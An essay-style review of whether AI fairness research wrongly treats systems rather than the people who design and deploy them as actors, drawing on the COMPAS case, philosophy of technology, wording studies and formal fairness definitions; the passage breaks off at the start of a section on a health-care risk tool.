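# Technological determinism in AI fairness research: blaming the system or the people who design it

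## What the charge of technological determinism means in fairness research

Algorithmic fairness is the research field that defines, measures and tries to reduce unjust differences in how automated systems treat people. It covers software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job, medical care or bail, and software that portrays people, such as image search. The field is young. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a movement of civil rights groups, academics and journalists that is little more than a decade old.

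Critics sometimes charge AI fairness research with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines the shape of society. They usually mean something narrower, the habit of explaining inequality by what a system does and leaving out who decided that it should. This habit is called technodeterminism for short. No single text makes the whole charge under this name. Historians and philosophers of technology make parts of it, and fairness researchers themselves make much of it.

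### One risk score, described twice

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. The case has become the field's standard example, and it can be told in two ways.

This account treats the algorithm as the actor. A computer program in Broward County, Florida, rated Brisha Borden, a black eighteen-year-old who had grabbed a child's bicycle, as high risk. It rated Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man with armed robbery convictions, as low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for stealing from a warehouse. Across the county, the program wrongly flagged black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones, so on this account the algorithm is biased.

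Much of *Machine Bias* by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reads this way, with a program that "spat out" scores and a formula that falsely flagged people. The numbers behind it are solid enough. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to court records. They had two full years of follow-up for 7,214 of them. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted scores of 5 or higher, the "medium" and "high" bands, as higher risk.

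| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low risk, among those re-arrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Re-arrested, among those scored higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis. The last row of the table gives its defenders some support, since a higher-risk label meant roughly the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. Narayanan notes that this sort of standard may be incompatible with equal error rates.

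The same case can also be described in terms of the people who designed COMPAS. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989 and built COMPAS around 137 questions, none of them about race. Brennan told the reporters that it is hard to avoid items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, because accuracy falls without them. When he and two colleagues published a validation study in 2009, they did not check whether the score wrongly labelled one group as higher risk more often than another.

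In 2008 the Broward sheriff's office, whose jails were under a court-appointed monitor, decided to use the scores to choose which defendants to release instead of building another jail. An official there said the county chose Northpointe's software because it was easy to use and produced simple charts. It cost about $22,000 a year. Judges then received the scores. Judge John Hurley raised Borden's bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, and she spent two nights in jail. Hurley later could not recall the case or whether the score had influenced him.

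Legislators also influenced the use of risk scores. In the 1980s they limited the discretion of judges and parole boards, and predicting who would reoffend became common again as states struggled to pay for the prisons they had filled. By 2016 a bill before Congress would have required risk assessments in federal prisons. Eric Holder, then Attorney General, had asked the US Sentencing Commission in 2014 to study whether the scores were biased, but by 2016 it had not started a study.

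Both versions are accurate and rely on facts reported by Angwin and colleagues, but they lead to different questions. Someone who reads the story about the algorithm wants the formula fixed, while someone who reads the longer story can ask why the sheriff's office bought a score before anyone had compared its errors by race, or why a judge set bond above the recommendation.

The longer story is also needed to say what harm the scores did, because the table shows only how often labels turned out wrong, not how many days anyone spent in jail because of them. The reporters found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention before trial in Broward, and noted that poverty could account for it, since poorer defendants have more trouble paying bond. The clearest evidence that a score changed an outcome comes from a Wisconsin judge, James Babler. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower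 and some tools, and the prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail as part of a plea deal. After seeing Zilly's high score, Babler threw out the deal and imposed two years in prison. He reduced the term to 18 months after Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, and said that he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

### Objectives and harms

An objective function is the measurable quantity that developers build a system to maximise or minimise. For a model that predicts re-arrest, it is usually some measure of prediction error. People choose both the function and the outcome against which error is measured. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the recidivism score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, while the company's validation study counted arrests that led to charges. Arrests differ from offences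 because they also depend on where police look.

The other two terms come from Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, who separated two kinds of harm in 2017. A system causes allocational harm when it unjustly withholds a good or opportunity, as when a defendant stays in jail because of a mistaken high score. It causes representational harm when it demeans, stereotypes, misnames or erases a group of people. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more pictures of men than of women. The search doesn't immediately deprive anyone of a job, but it slowly damages what people believe about a group. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) adds, following Crawford, that such beliefs often lie at the root of allocational harms.

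Researchers have studied stereotyping more than allocational harms. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett and colleagues sorted papers on bias in language technology. Among the papers proposing techniques, they listed four under allocational harms and several dozen under stereotyping.

Writers can easily use either definition without mentioning a person who did anything. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) defines allocational harm in terms of opportunities or resources that "are withheld", without saying by whom. The omission is understandable in a definition that has to cover many cases, but it is a small example of what the critics object to.

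### The classical thesis

The older debate is about whether technology determines the course of history. Its stock example is Karl Marx's claim that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) split this claim into two propositions and asked how much of each he could defend.

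One proposition is that technology advances in a fixed order, which Heilbroner thought was roughly true. As evidence, he noted that inventors often arrive at the same device at the same time, that nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, and that scientists can sensibly predict some of what will be possible decades ahead. He also argued that each stage has to wait for the one before because it depends on earlier knowledge and industry. A steam engine requires some knowledge of steam, but also workshops that can cast large iron cylinders accurately, and those workshops require an industry with capital. He conceded that none of this proved the order was fixed.

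Heilbroner was more careful about his other proposition, that a given technology imposes a pattern of social relations. Steam-driven machinery needed workers who came to the factory and kept to its timetable, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union ran much the same machinery as the capitalist countries under a different political order, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He also repeated a warning against crediting the typewriter with bringing women into offices, because Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Engineers also design machines to suit the wages and schooling of the available workers, so society shapes technology too. He settled for what William James had called "soft determinism".

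Even the mill is a doubtful example, because feudal lords may have strongly influenced which kind was used. The sociologist MacKenzie cites the historian Marc Bloch, whose work suggests that lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they preferred centralised water mills, where they could more easily extract dues from the peasants.

Later writers tried to pin down what the word meant. Bruce Bimber, in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection that Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx edited in 1994, found three different accounts going under one name:

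- On the normative account, technology seems to govern because people have let standards such as efficiency crowd out moral and political ones.
- On the unintended-consequences account, technology has social effects that nobody foresaw and nobody controls.
- The nomological account (from the Greek for "law") holds that technological causes produce social effects in a law-like way, whatever people happen to want.

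Bimber argued that only the nomological account deserves to be called technological determinism, since the others depend on people's values or ignorance. He also thought the nomological account was implausible as a theory of history, and wanted to drop the vocabulary of determinism from the discussion.

Smith and Marx drew a coarser distinction, between hard and soft determinism. Hard determinists attribute the power to change society to technology itself. Soft determinists also see technology as a strong influence, but as part of an economy, a culture and a political order. Salsone, Stein and colleagues explain in the textbook chapter *Technological Determinism* that, in the soft view, social context affects whether people adopt a technology and what it does once they have.

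Thomas Hughes's chapter in the collection is particularly useful for thinking about software in public agencies. He proposed that large technical systems gather momentum. While a system is young, the choices of the people around it explain most of what happens. Once it is old and many people depend on it, it becomes hard to change and begins to look like an outside force. Broward County fits this pattern fairly well. The officials who picked COMPAS in 2008 had other products to choose from, but a judge some years later found a score already in the file.

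### Social shaping and the Long Island bridges

Most historians and sociologists of technology now ask which groups wanted what from a device and whose wishes prevailed, an approach called social shaping or social constructivism. Andrew Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism* credits Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's work in the 1980s with helping to free the field from the idea that science sets a single path for technology. There are nearly always other workable designs. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have burned gas but use electric motors because the electric power industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago.

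The political theorist Langdon Winner doesn't fit neatly into either camp. He argued in 1980 that artefacts have politics, meaning that people can build an arrangement of power into a physical thing, which keeps its effect after they are gone. He famously claimed that Robert Moses, the official who shaped much of modern New York, had bridges over Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, and so kept poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from Jones Beach, which he had developed. Winner also made the stronger suggestion that some technologies, such as nuclear power, may require a particular kind of political authority in any society that adopts them.

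In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges replied that the evidence does not support the bridge story. The law already barred buses and commercial vehicles from parkways, so the height of the bridges made little difference to who could use the road. Planners elsewhere in the United States also built low parkway bridges, and visitors could reach the beach by other routes. Joerges's objection does not settle what Moses thought of black New Yorkers or refute Winner's general claim, but it does remove that claim's best example. Winner

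 traced the exclusion to the bridges and their designer, whereas Joerges's account implies that investigators should look at least as closely at the traffic rules and whoever wrote them.

Neither man thought the bridges had their effects on their own. Almost the same disagreement applies to COMPAS. Someone who wants to know why Zilly received two years in prison can look at Northpointe's formula, or at the rules and habits that let a judge treat a score made for other purposes as a reason to imprison someone.

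### What the critics are charging

By the standards of this literature, "determinism" describes fairness research only loosely. Hardly anyone in the field claims that risk scores follow one another in a fixed order, or that a scoring formula produces a certain type of society. A researcher who proposes a fairer version of a model assumes that the model could have been different, which a hard determinist denies. Bimber's nomological account is absent from the field, but his other two come closer. Green and Hu, in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object that machine learning researchers reduce fairness to statistical metrics when the questions are political and ethical, which is more or less the normative account. The unintended-consequences account appears in the abstract of Crawford's 2017 NeurIPS keynote, *The Trouble with Bias*, where bias often comes to light only after a system has been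 producing unfair results. The abstract also lists "the system goals" among the causes of bias, as if the goals were the system's own.

Plainer forms of technological determinism appear mostly outside fairness research. In *AI for Everyone?*, Verdegem sees a new era of it among governments and businesses that assume AI is inevitable. Fairness researchers seldom say that. Critics fault them for taking a particular deployment as given and asking only how to make it less unequal. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) report this warning from recent scholarship, that technical work treats bad features of the status quo as fixed. They accept that the warning has force but defend a role for computing research.

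The charge of technological determinism is also made about remedies. Reiber (2026), in *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects*, examined Mechanism Design for Social Good, a research agenda that Rediet Abebe and Kira Goldner set out in 2018 to widen access to opportunity. He found that technology was the main element of change in each area they covered: text-message services for farmers, algorithms against hiring discrimination, and optimised waiting lists for housing. Housing markets and the legacy of colonialism were treated as background conditions to work within. Because Reiber's short position paper examines a single programmatic article, it shows that the pattern exists but provides little evidence of how common it is. His criticism also differs from the complaint about COMPAS because it concerns crediting technology with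 solving a problem rather than blaming it for causing one.

Because the charge is loose, people can slide from a part of it that is easy to show to a part that is not. It is better taken as three claims:

1. Fairness researchers write as if systems act.
2. The inequalities they study trace back to human choices.
3. Writing as if systems act keeps readers and researchers from seeing those choices.

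The claim about writing is the easiest to check, because it only requires reading papers and counting the sentences that treat a system as the actor. Examples are easy to find, but a handful does not show that researchers habitually write this way, and not every such sentence is a mistake. "The algorithm flagged her" may be just shorthand, like saying that a thermostat turned the heating off.

The inequalities in COMPAS trace back to human choices up to a point. Northpointe chose the questions, the sheriff's office chose the product, and judges set the bonds and the sentences. But none of them chose the gap in rearrest rates that ProPublica found. In its sample, 51 per cent of black defendants were arrested again within two years, against 39 per cent of white defendants. Policing, poverty and a long history lie behind that gap, and some of it may reflect structural injustice, which many people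 produce while acting within accepted rules. The term "human choices" can be broadened to cover all of this, but then it no longer identifies anyone in particular, which is what the critics promised to do.

The accusation depends mostly on the claim about concealment, which has the least direct support. *Machine Bias* fits that claim poorly, since the reporters wrote of an algorithm that made mistakes but also named the founders, the officials and the judges. The response to the article fits it better. Narayanan observes that the large body of research and advocacy that followed focused mainly on the racial disparity, and he asks whether COMPAS would have been just without that disparity. Courts would still have been holding people for crimes they had not committed, based on calculations that the defendants could not inspect.

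His explanation for the narrowing, however, has little to do with grammar. Computer scientists got a tractable mathematical problem, lawyers got new questions under familiar statutes, journalists got a story readers understood immediately, and companies got a criticism they could tolerate. Any of these could have drawn attention away from sheriffs and legislators even if every paper had been carefully worded. To show that wording also contributes, a researcher would have to hold the facts of a case constant, change only who or what is named as the actor, and see whether readers blame different people.

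## How fairness research comes to treat the system as the actor

Researchers can overlook the people behind a system because of careless wording, because of how they formulate a fairness problem mathematically, or because their field rewards work on discrimination by algorithms more than work on sheriffs and legislators. A paper may name every official involved and still test only a model's predictions.

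### Grammar

A writer describing Broward County could say, "The sheriff's office used Northpointe's scores to decide which defendants to release." The writer can leave the sheriff's office out of that sentence in several ordinary ways.

| Construction | Rewritten sentence | What the reader no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| System as subject | "The algorithm decided which defendants to release." | That officials chose to rely on the scores |
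| Passive without an agent | "Defendants were selected for release using risk scores." | Who selected them |
| Abstract noun | "Risk-based release requires better governance." | Who runs the releases, and who should supervise them |

The sentence about the algorithm is false unless officials released people automatically according to their scores, but the other two could be accurate. Linguists call the last device nominalisation, or turning a verb into a noun. A sentence about "governance" is grammatically complete even if it doesn't say who governs.

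Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, discusses more examples from writing about generative AI in universities. "Governance is needed" leaves out who calls the meetings, who pays and who enforces the result. "Policy requires disclosure" names a document instead of the administrators who wrote and approved it. Poudyal recommends spelling out the duty. Instead of "verify AI outputs", an author can write that students must check facts and citations against particular sources before submitting work, that teachers set the standard of evidence, and that the university handles disputes. This takes more words and forces the author to find out who is supposed to do what.

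Poudyal also distinguishes between being the grammatical subject of a verb, producing effects, having the authority to judge, and being answerable for the result. Software can do the first two without the others. But readers may confuse them. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), verbs such as "say" can encourage people to see the sentence's subject as a speaker with intentions, though the overview does not call grammar a cause of this mistake.

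### Counting the wording

Researchers have mostly counted human-like descriptions of technology, which are similar to what the critics complain about, but not the same. In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) used a language model to estimate how well the words around a technology's name would fit a human. They applied the measure to 15 years of research papers and found that scores rose steadily, with papers about language models scoring highest. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on.

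*Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) covers the first 100 abstracts from that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference on language technology. Of the 81 that dealt with language models, 32 used human-like terms. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) breaks the association's papers down by subfield and puts "Ethics and NLP" among those with the highest share of such abstracts. This is awkward for the field, since people who write about the ethics of language technology might be expected to be more careful with their wording.

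But human-like wording and the omission of designers can easily occur without each other. "The model understands the question" makes the model sound human but conceals no one's misconduct. "Acme's model thinks you are a bad risk" also makes the model sound human, but it names the company. "The application was refused" uses no human-like wording, yet it doesn't mention the lender at all.

Poudyal's study comes closer to measuring the omission. It covers the titles and abstracts of 366 publications on generative AI in higher education, dated between November 2022 and 14 August 2026. Poudyal listed words for five kinds of actor and counted how often each appeared. Poudyal also counted how often an actor came before a verb from a set list in the same sentence, with at most six words between them.

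| Actor | Times named | Times paired with a listed verb |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2,050 | 447 |
| Students | 1,385 | 354 |
| Institutions | 545 | 91 |
| Educators | 389 | 81 |
| Providers or developers | 25 | 6 |

Of the 447 verbs paired with AI, 352 were action verbs such as "create" or "support". None made AI responsible for anything. Poudyal also collected 166 expressions of duty, such as "must" and "accountable for". Only two placed the duty on a provider or developer, and 33 placed it on nobody in particular.

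Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Poudyal selected publications about generative AI, so AI was bound to come up constantly. The study also flagged 800 passive constructions, 780 of them without an agent, but academic abstracts are full of harmless passives about data collection. The provider count of 25 is more striking because the companies that train these systems and set the terms of access hardly appear. However, that count depends on which words Poudyal treated as naming a provider, and a company missing from an abstract may appear in the body of the paper.

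The subject was higher education, so the table illustrates a method but doesn't provide a finding about fairness research. Researchers could apply it to papers on lending or bail, with separate word lists for developers, owners and the agencies that use a system. Poudyal recommends using full texts and having a second person code the same material, and both would matter there too.

### The formal set-up

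In a standard fairness problem, a researcher starts with a table of past cases. Each row contains some facts about a person, the group the person belongs to (A) and a recorded outcome (Y), such as whether the police arrested the person again within two years. A model uses the facts to produce a prediction (Ŷ), and the researcher compares the predictions across groups. One common test, which COMPAS failed, is equality of false positive rates:

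P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = black) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = white)

In words, among people with no new arrest, the same share of each group should receive a high-risk label.

People have already made several decisions before the researcher writes this down. The table covers the people the county chose to score, and the outcome is whatever the police and courts recorded. The prediction matters only because an agency intends to act on it. The test evaluates none of these decisions, because it applies only to Ŷ. In *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of 58 sources critical of the field's methods, Weinberg (2022) cites Mitchell and colleagues' observation that mathematical definitions of fairness leave the choice of learning problem outside the evaluation. Mitchell and colleagues also identified assumptions that usually come with the set-up, including that a decision about one person doesn't affect outcomes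 for others, and that wrongly refusing a loan does the same harm to every applicant who would have repaid it.

The best-known criticism of this set-up comes from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They describe a "framing trap", the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. In what they call the algorithmic frame, a researcher asks only how well a model's outputs match the labels, and so cannot define fairness. Most fairness research uses a wider data frame, in which the researcher can also question the inputs and labels. Selbst and colleagues want a sociotechnical frame that also includes the people and institutions that act on the output.

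Their main example is a pretrial hearing, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant, set bail or detain them. A risk tool predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released, but the court's output is the judge's decision, not the prediction. The vendor might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses certain thresholds, but judges follow such recommendations inconsistently. Some defer to the score, some ignore it and some may depart from it more often for one group than another.

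The gap is easy to see once the judge's decision (D, with 1 meaning detention) enters the calculation. For each group, the share of people who would not have been re-arrested but whom the judge detains is:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Y = 0, A) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) + P(D = 1 | Ŷ = 0, Y = 0, A) × P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, A)

The vendor's guarantee covers only how often the tool gives each label, not how often the judge detains people with that label. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 30 per cent of the harmless defendants in each group, and so passes the test exactly. The judge releases everyone without a flag, but detains 80 per cent of the flagged black defendants and 50 per cent of the flagged white ones. The judge then detains 24 per cent of harmless black defendants and 15 per cent of harmless white defendants, a disparity that nobody could find by examining the tool alone.

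After Kentucky introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than black defendants, according to research quoted by Narayanan. The researchers attributed the difference to how judges in different regions responded, not to the tool being more biased than the judges had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient in setting bail.

Computer scientists have professional reasons for leaving the judge out of their models. They are trained to admire code that works anywhere, and the same classifier can predict loan defaults, re-arrests or poor job performance. Selbst and colleagues point out that a model that included one court's habits would be much harder to reuse, even in another court. They call the temptation to move a solution between settings the portability trap. One paper they cite describes a "fair wrapper" that can be put around any classifier.

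Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, examined 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering. All 45 defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how results are distributed, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the system. But 19 also defined it partly by how decisions are made, requiring the process to be impartial, consistent and respectful. The common metrics they reviewed are narrower than this broader definition, since they compare predictions or outcomes across groups.

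The formal set-up can reasonably be defended. A researcher who shows that a tool wrongly flags one group more often than another has learned something useful, and can report it without taking a view on who is to blame. Selbst and colleagues call abstraction essential to computer science and most individual fairness papers excellent on their own terms, but they object to treating a result about the tool as a result about the court.

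Their remedy also stops short of what critics of technodeterminism want, because a wider analysis can include a system's users without including its owner. A researcher could add a careful statistical model of judges and still take for granted that the county would buy a risk score, that Northpointe would sell one, and that the court would detain people for what they might do.

### Why the frame was attractive

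Narayanan says the focus on racial disparity arose because it suited computer scientists, lawyers, journalists and companies. He once thought of the fairness community as his intellectual home and co-wrote a textbook on fairness and machine learning, though he has since called writing it an exercise in disillusionment.

For computer scientists, his explanation overlaps with the framing trap, because a researcher who leaves the court out of the analysis gets a problem with a definite answer. Legal scholars had new questions to answer about how existing discrimination law applies to automated hiring and lending. It would have been less clear what they could contribute if the central question had been how to reform hiring. Journalists would have had a harder time covering a missing right of appeal, which seldom causes as much outrage as a racial disparity. After *Machine Bias*, academics argued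 at length over whether unequal error rates mattered, but this had little effect on public opinion.

Civil rights groups and scholars of inequality also had good strategic reasons to focus on the system. Bias is much easier to measure in one centralised system that scores everybody than in the scattered judgments of hundreds of officials. The novelty of the technology also made old inequalities newsworthy again. Advocates could present their demands as the enforcement of existing law, which seemed to avoid a partisan fight over redistribution. Narayanan thinks this was an illusion, because someone still has to decide how much disparity is acceptable.

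Companies relabelled the complaint about biased outputs "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" and responded with technical adjustments and voluntary procedures, which suited them better than systemic reform. Narayanan's clearest example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested a video-interview tool called Retorio, they got much higher scores from the same video after digitally adding a bookshelf behind the candidate or glasses to the candidate's face, a flaw that a tool could have even if it treated every racial group alike.

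In the hiring case, employers use automated screening mostly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely for the psychologists and engineers who build the tools, so poorer applicants bear most of the indignity of performing for a machine. This unequal treatment comes from employers' choices about which applicants to screen. The usual metrics cannot detect those choices, so each screening tool could pass every fairness test.

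This corporate preference has older precedents. In Weinberg's account, which draws on Ochigame, American civil rights and feminist activists challenged insurers' use of risk classes in pricing. The industry replied that actuarial fairness was a complex and apolitical technical matter. The debate then shifted from whether insurers should sort people this way at all to whether their predictions were accurate.

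Other writers examine the pressures on researchers. Real Life's *Odd Numbers* argues that companies and wealthy philanthropists influence research through their sense of what is realistic, so that opposition to surveillance turns into proposals for facial recognition that works on every face. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) identifies machine learning methods, evaluation metrics and institutional norms that resist scrutiny, and does not consider researchers' limited use of critical scholarship a coincidence. But sponsors don't always get the conclusions they might like. Weinberg's highly critical survey was part of a project funded by the US National Science Foundation in collaboration with Amazon. The call for proposals assumed that AI was beneficial and sought to encourage its acceptance.

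Narayanan admits that he is generalizing, and he doesn't survey researchers' motives. His account is plausible partly because it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. It explains why people concentrated on disparities better than it explains why they would blame software for them. The two are connected in practice because a bias audit examines a product, so its findings are about the product and the obvious response is to change it.

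### The earlier dispute over "algorithmic power"

Well before the COMPAS investigation, sociologists had argued about whether algorithms hold power. Scott Lash (2007) and David Beer (2009), among others, described algorithms as a new source of power in everyday life. In *On Organising Algorithms*, Neyland (2015) thought such work perhaps tended towards the dramatic, looking for broad social trends at the expense of particular cases.

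Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013), in *Governing Algorithms*, went further and questioned whether "the algorithm" was a coherent object of study. They collected examples of how people talk about algorithms, including claims that algorithms compete for people's living rooms and have written symphonies as moving as Beethoven's, and asked what algorithms "do". In 2016 Ziewitz again pointed out how odd it is to depict algorithms as rulers of people's lives while also calling them too obscure to understand. *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* adopts his term for this story, the "algorithmic drama", and quotes a quip popular among critical scholars, "the algorithm is gonna get you".

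Gillespie's essay on the word "algorithm" is the most useful contribution for fairness research. The draft, *Algorithm* (2014), explains that engineers use the word for a series of steps, which seldom contains the important values. More of them enter when people choose a goal, pick something measurable to stand for it, prepare the training data and adjust the thresholds. Outsiders use "algorithm" for the steps, all of this work and the staff who do it. The shorthand lets a reporter question a system's effects without knowing its parts, but it makes the staff easy to forget. *Keyword* (2016), the published version, describes scholars as "more ready to proclaim the impact of algorithms than to say what they are".

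Gillespie did not conclude that people should stop using the shorthand. Critics who attack "Facebook's algorithm" may well mean Facebook, and the possessive can attribute the system's behaviour to the company. But the phrase can also help the company, since blaming its algorithm may shift responsibility away from the firm that designed it. A researcher therefore can't tell from the words alone whether a sentence about an algorithm accuses a company or protects it. Treating the company and its algorithm as identical is also misleading, because a platform's staff may remove some obscene images by hand and leave software to remove others, and software doesn't always serve its owner's aims.

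Neyland's own fieldwork shows what the sceptics wanted instead. He spent three years with a project developing video surveillance for an airport and a train operator. The software was meant to show security staff only suspicious events, such as abandoned luggage. It sent an alert if a luggage-shaped object separated from a human-shaped one, stayed still, and remained more than *x* metres away for more than *y* seconds. The computer scientists set *x* and *y* together with the transport operators. "The system detects abandoned luggage" is a fair summary, but people in the project could change the numbers that determined what counted as abandoned. Staff also had to accept or reject the software's candidates for who had left the bag.

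In *Big Data from the Bottom Up*, Couldry and Powell also criticised theories of algorithmic power for paying too little attention to the agency of the people subject to it. They pointed to community organisations that use data analysis for their own purposes.

Beer came to share much of the sceptics' caution. In *The Social Power of Algorithms*, Beer (2017) noted that the idea of algorithmic power often rests on the assumption that algorithms have some kind of agency. He warned that it was probably a mistake to study an algorithm apart from the people who design it and the commercial interests that influence the result. He still thought the *idea* of the algorithm could be powerful, because an organisation can use it to make a decision look objective, which doesn't require the software to have any agency.

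### Is the charge a caricature?

The obvious reply to the critics is that the field's most famous books describe the people and companies behind the systems. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) describes how Washington's schools chancellor, Michelle Rhee, introduced a scoring system under which teachers lost their jobs. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) connects degrading search results about black women and girls to Google's interests as an advertising company. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) describes how the administration of Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, hired IBM to automate welfare applications. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) discusses designers who build racial hierarchy into products they present as neutral.

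It would be unfair to judge the first three books by their titles, which make mathematics, algorithms or automation sound like the culprit. Narayanan cites Eubanks for the warning that technology distracts from society's failed approach to poverty, and Benjamin for the view that statistical disparities may be symptoms of something deeper. Much of the criticism of the field is already in its best-known works.

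Technical researchers have also criticised themselves. Selbst and colleagues presented the framing trap at the field's conference, and wrote as people who had done the work they criticised. Many of the 58 sources in Weinberg's survey address the same weaknesses, and Weinberg looked for conference papers mainly at that conference.

The charge is stronger against other people's repetitions of these arguments than against the originals. Lee and Björklund Larsen observe that people increasingly argue that algorithms "automate inequality" or reproduce racism. The first phrase closely echoes Eubanks's title but leaves out the governor and IBM. Cheng and colleagues' finding about headlines fits this pattern, although they measured human-like wording, not the loss of names.

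Naming people is also too weak a test. A technical paper can mention Northpointe in its introduction and then use its equations only to analyze the scores. A stricter test would be whether the named person's decision is part of the explanation and whether the proposed remedy would change that decision. Eubanks's account of Indiana passes because the state's decision to automate is part of what went wrong. A paper that mentions the sheriff often but proposes only a recalibrated risk score does not pass.

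Blaming a system can still prompt its owners to act. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with several changes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a CV-screening tool found to be gender-biased, and British police changes to a risk tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. In both cases the complaint was about what the software did, and each organisation knew who was supposed to fix it.

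## Where designers' decisions enter a system that allocates goods

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their regular doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to pick out candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of them, using rare access to its inputs, its scores and patients' later medical records. Readers can use the study to trace the system from its aim to its outcome and see where people made decisions.

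### The decision rule

Developers start with the records of n past patients. For each patient i, they have some facts, xᵢ, and an outcome, yᵢ. They then look for the model f that makes the average error on those records as small as possible:

f = the model g in F that minimises (1/n) Σ L(g(xᵢ), yᵢ)

F is the set of models the developers are willing to consider. L, the loss function, is a formula for how much each error counts. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system on people, then applies a simple rule to each new person:

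treat person x if f(x) > t

If there are k places and staff fill them from the top of the list, the threshold t is the score of the person ranked k + 1. Arrangements vary, but the work usually divides like this:

| Decision | Part of the rule | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to predict at all | Having a rule of this kind | Managers of the organisation that hands out the good |
| Target variable (the recorded outcome to predict) | y | The developer, sometimes with the client's managers |
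| Data | x and the n past cases | The developer, within the limits of the law and existing records |
| Loss function | L | The developer's data scientists |
| Fairness constraint | A limit on which models belong in F | The developer, or a client or regulator who insists on one |
| Threshold | t | The deployer |
| Number of places | k | Whoever sets the programme's budget |
| What follows a score | "treat" | The deployer's managers and front-line staff |

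A developer's owners can overrule its staff on any of the technical choices.

Designers decide to predict before they do any mathematics, so the decision is easy to miss. A health system that wants to give places in an extra nursing program to the patients who would benefit most needs to know how much better each patient would do with the nursing than without it. Past records don't show this directly. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems instead assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict patients' needs. The assumption is reasonable but could be wrong for some patients, such as those too ill for extra appointments to make much difference.

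### Six invented patients

No database records health need directly, so developers must choose a recorded outcome to stand in for it. The makers of this tool chose a patient's total medical costs over the coming year. An invented example shows how much can depend on that choice. Six patients are candidates for a programme, and every prediction about them proves exactly right.

| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted chronic illnesses | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
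|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $14,000 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | $12,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Carl | $9,000 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Dina | $7,000 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Evan | $5,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Faye | $3,000 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Carl and Dina are the sickest, but they live far from a clinic and can't easily take time off work, so their bills are smaller than Ana's and Ben's. Suppose the programme has two places. If it ranks patients by cost, t is $9,000 and the places go to Ana and Ben. If it ranks them by illness, t is 3 and the places go to Carl and Dina. Predicting cost more accurately would not help Carl and Dina, because the cost model's predictions were already correct.

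With four places, both rankings select the same four people, so the choice of target makes no difference. The damage from a poor target therefore depends partly on how many places someone has paid for.

### What the real tool did

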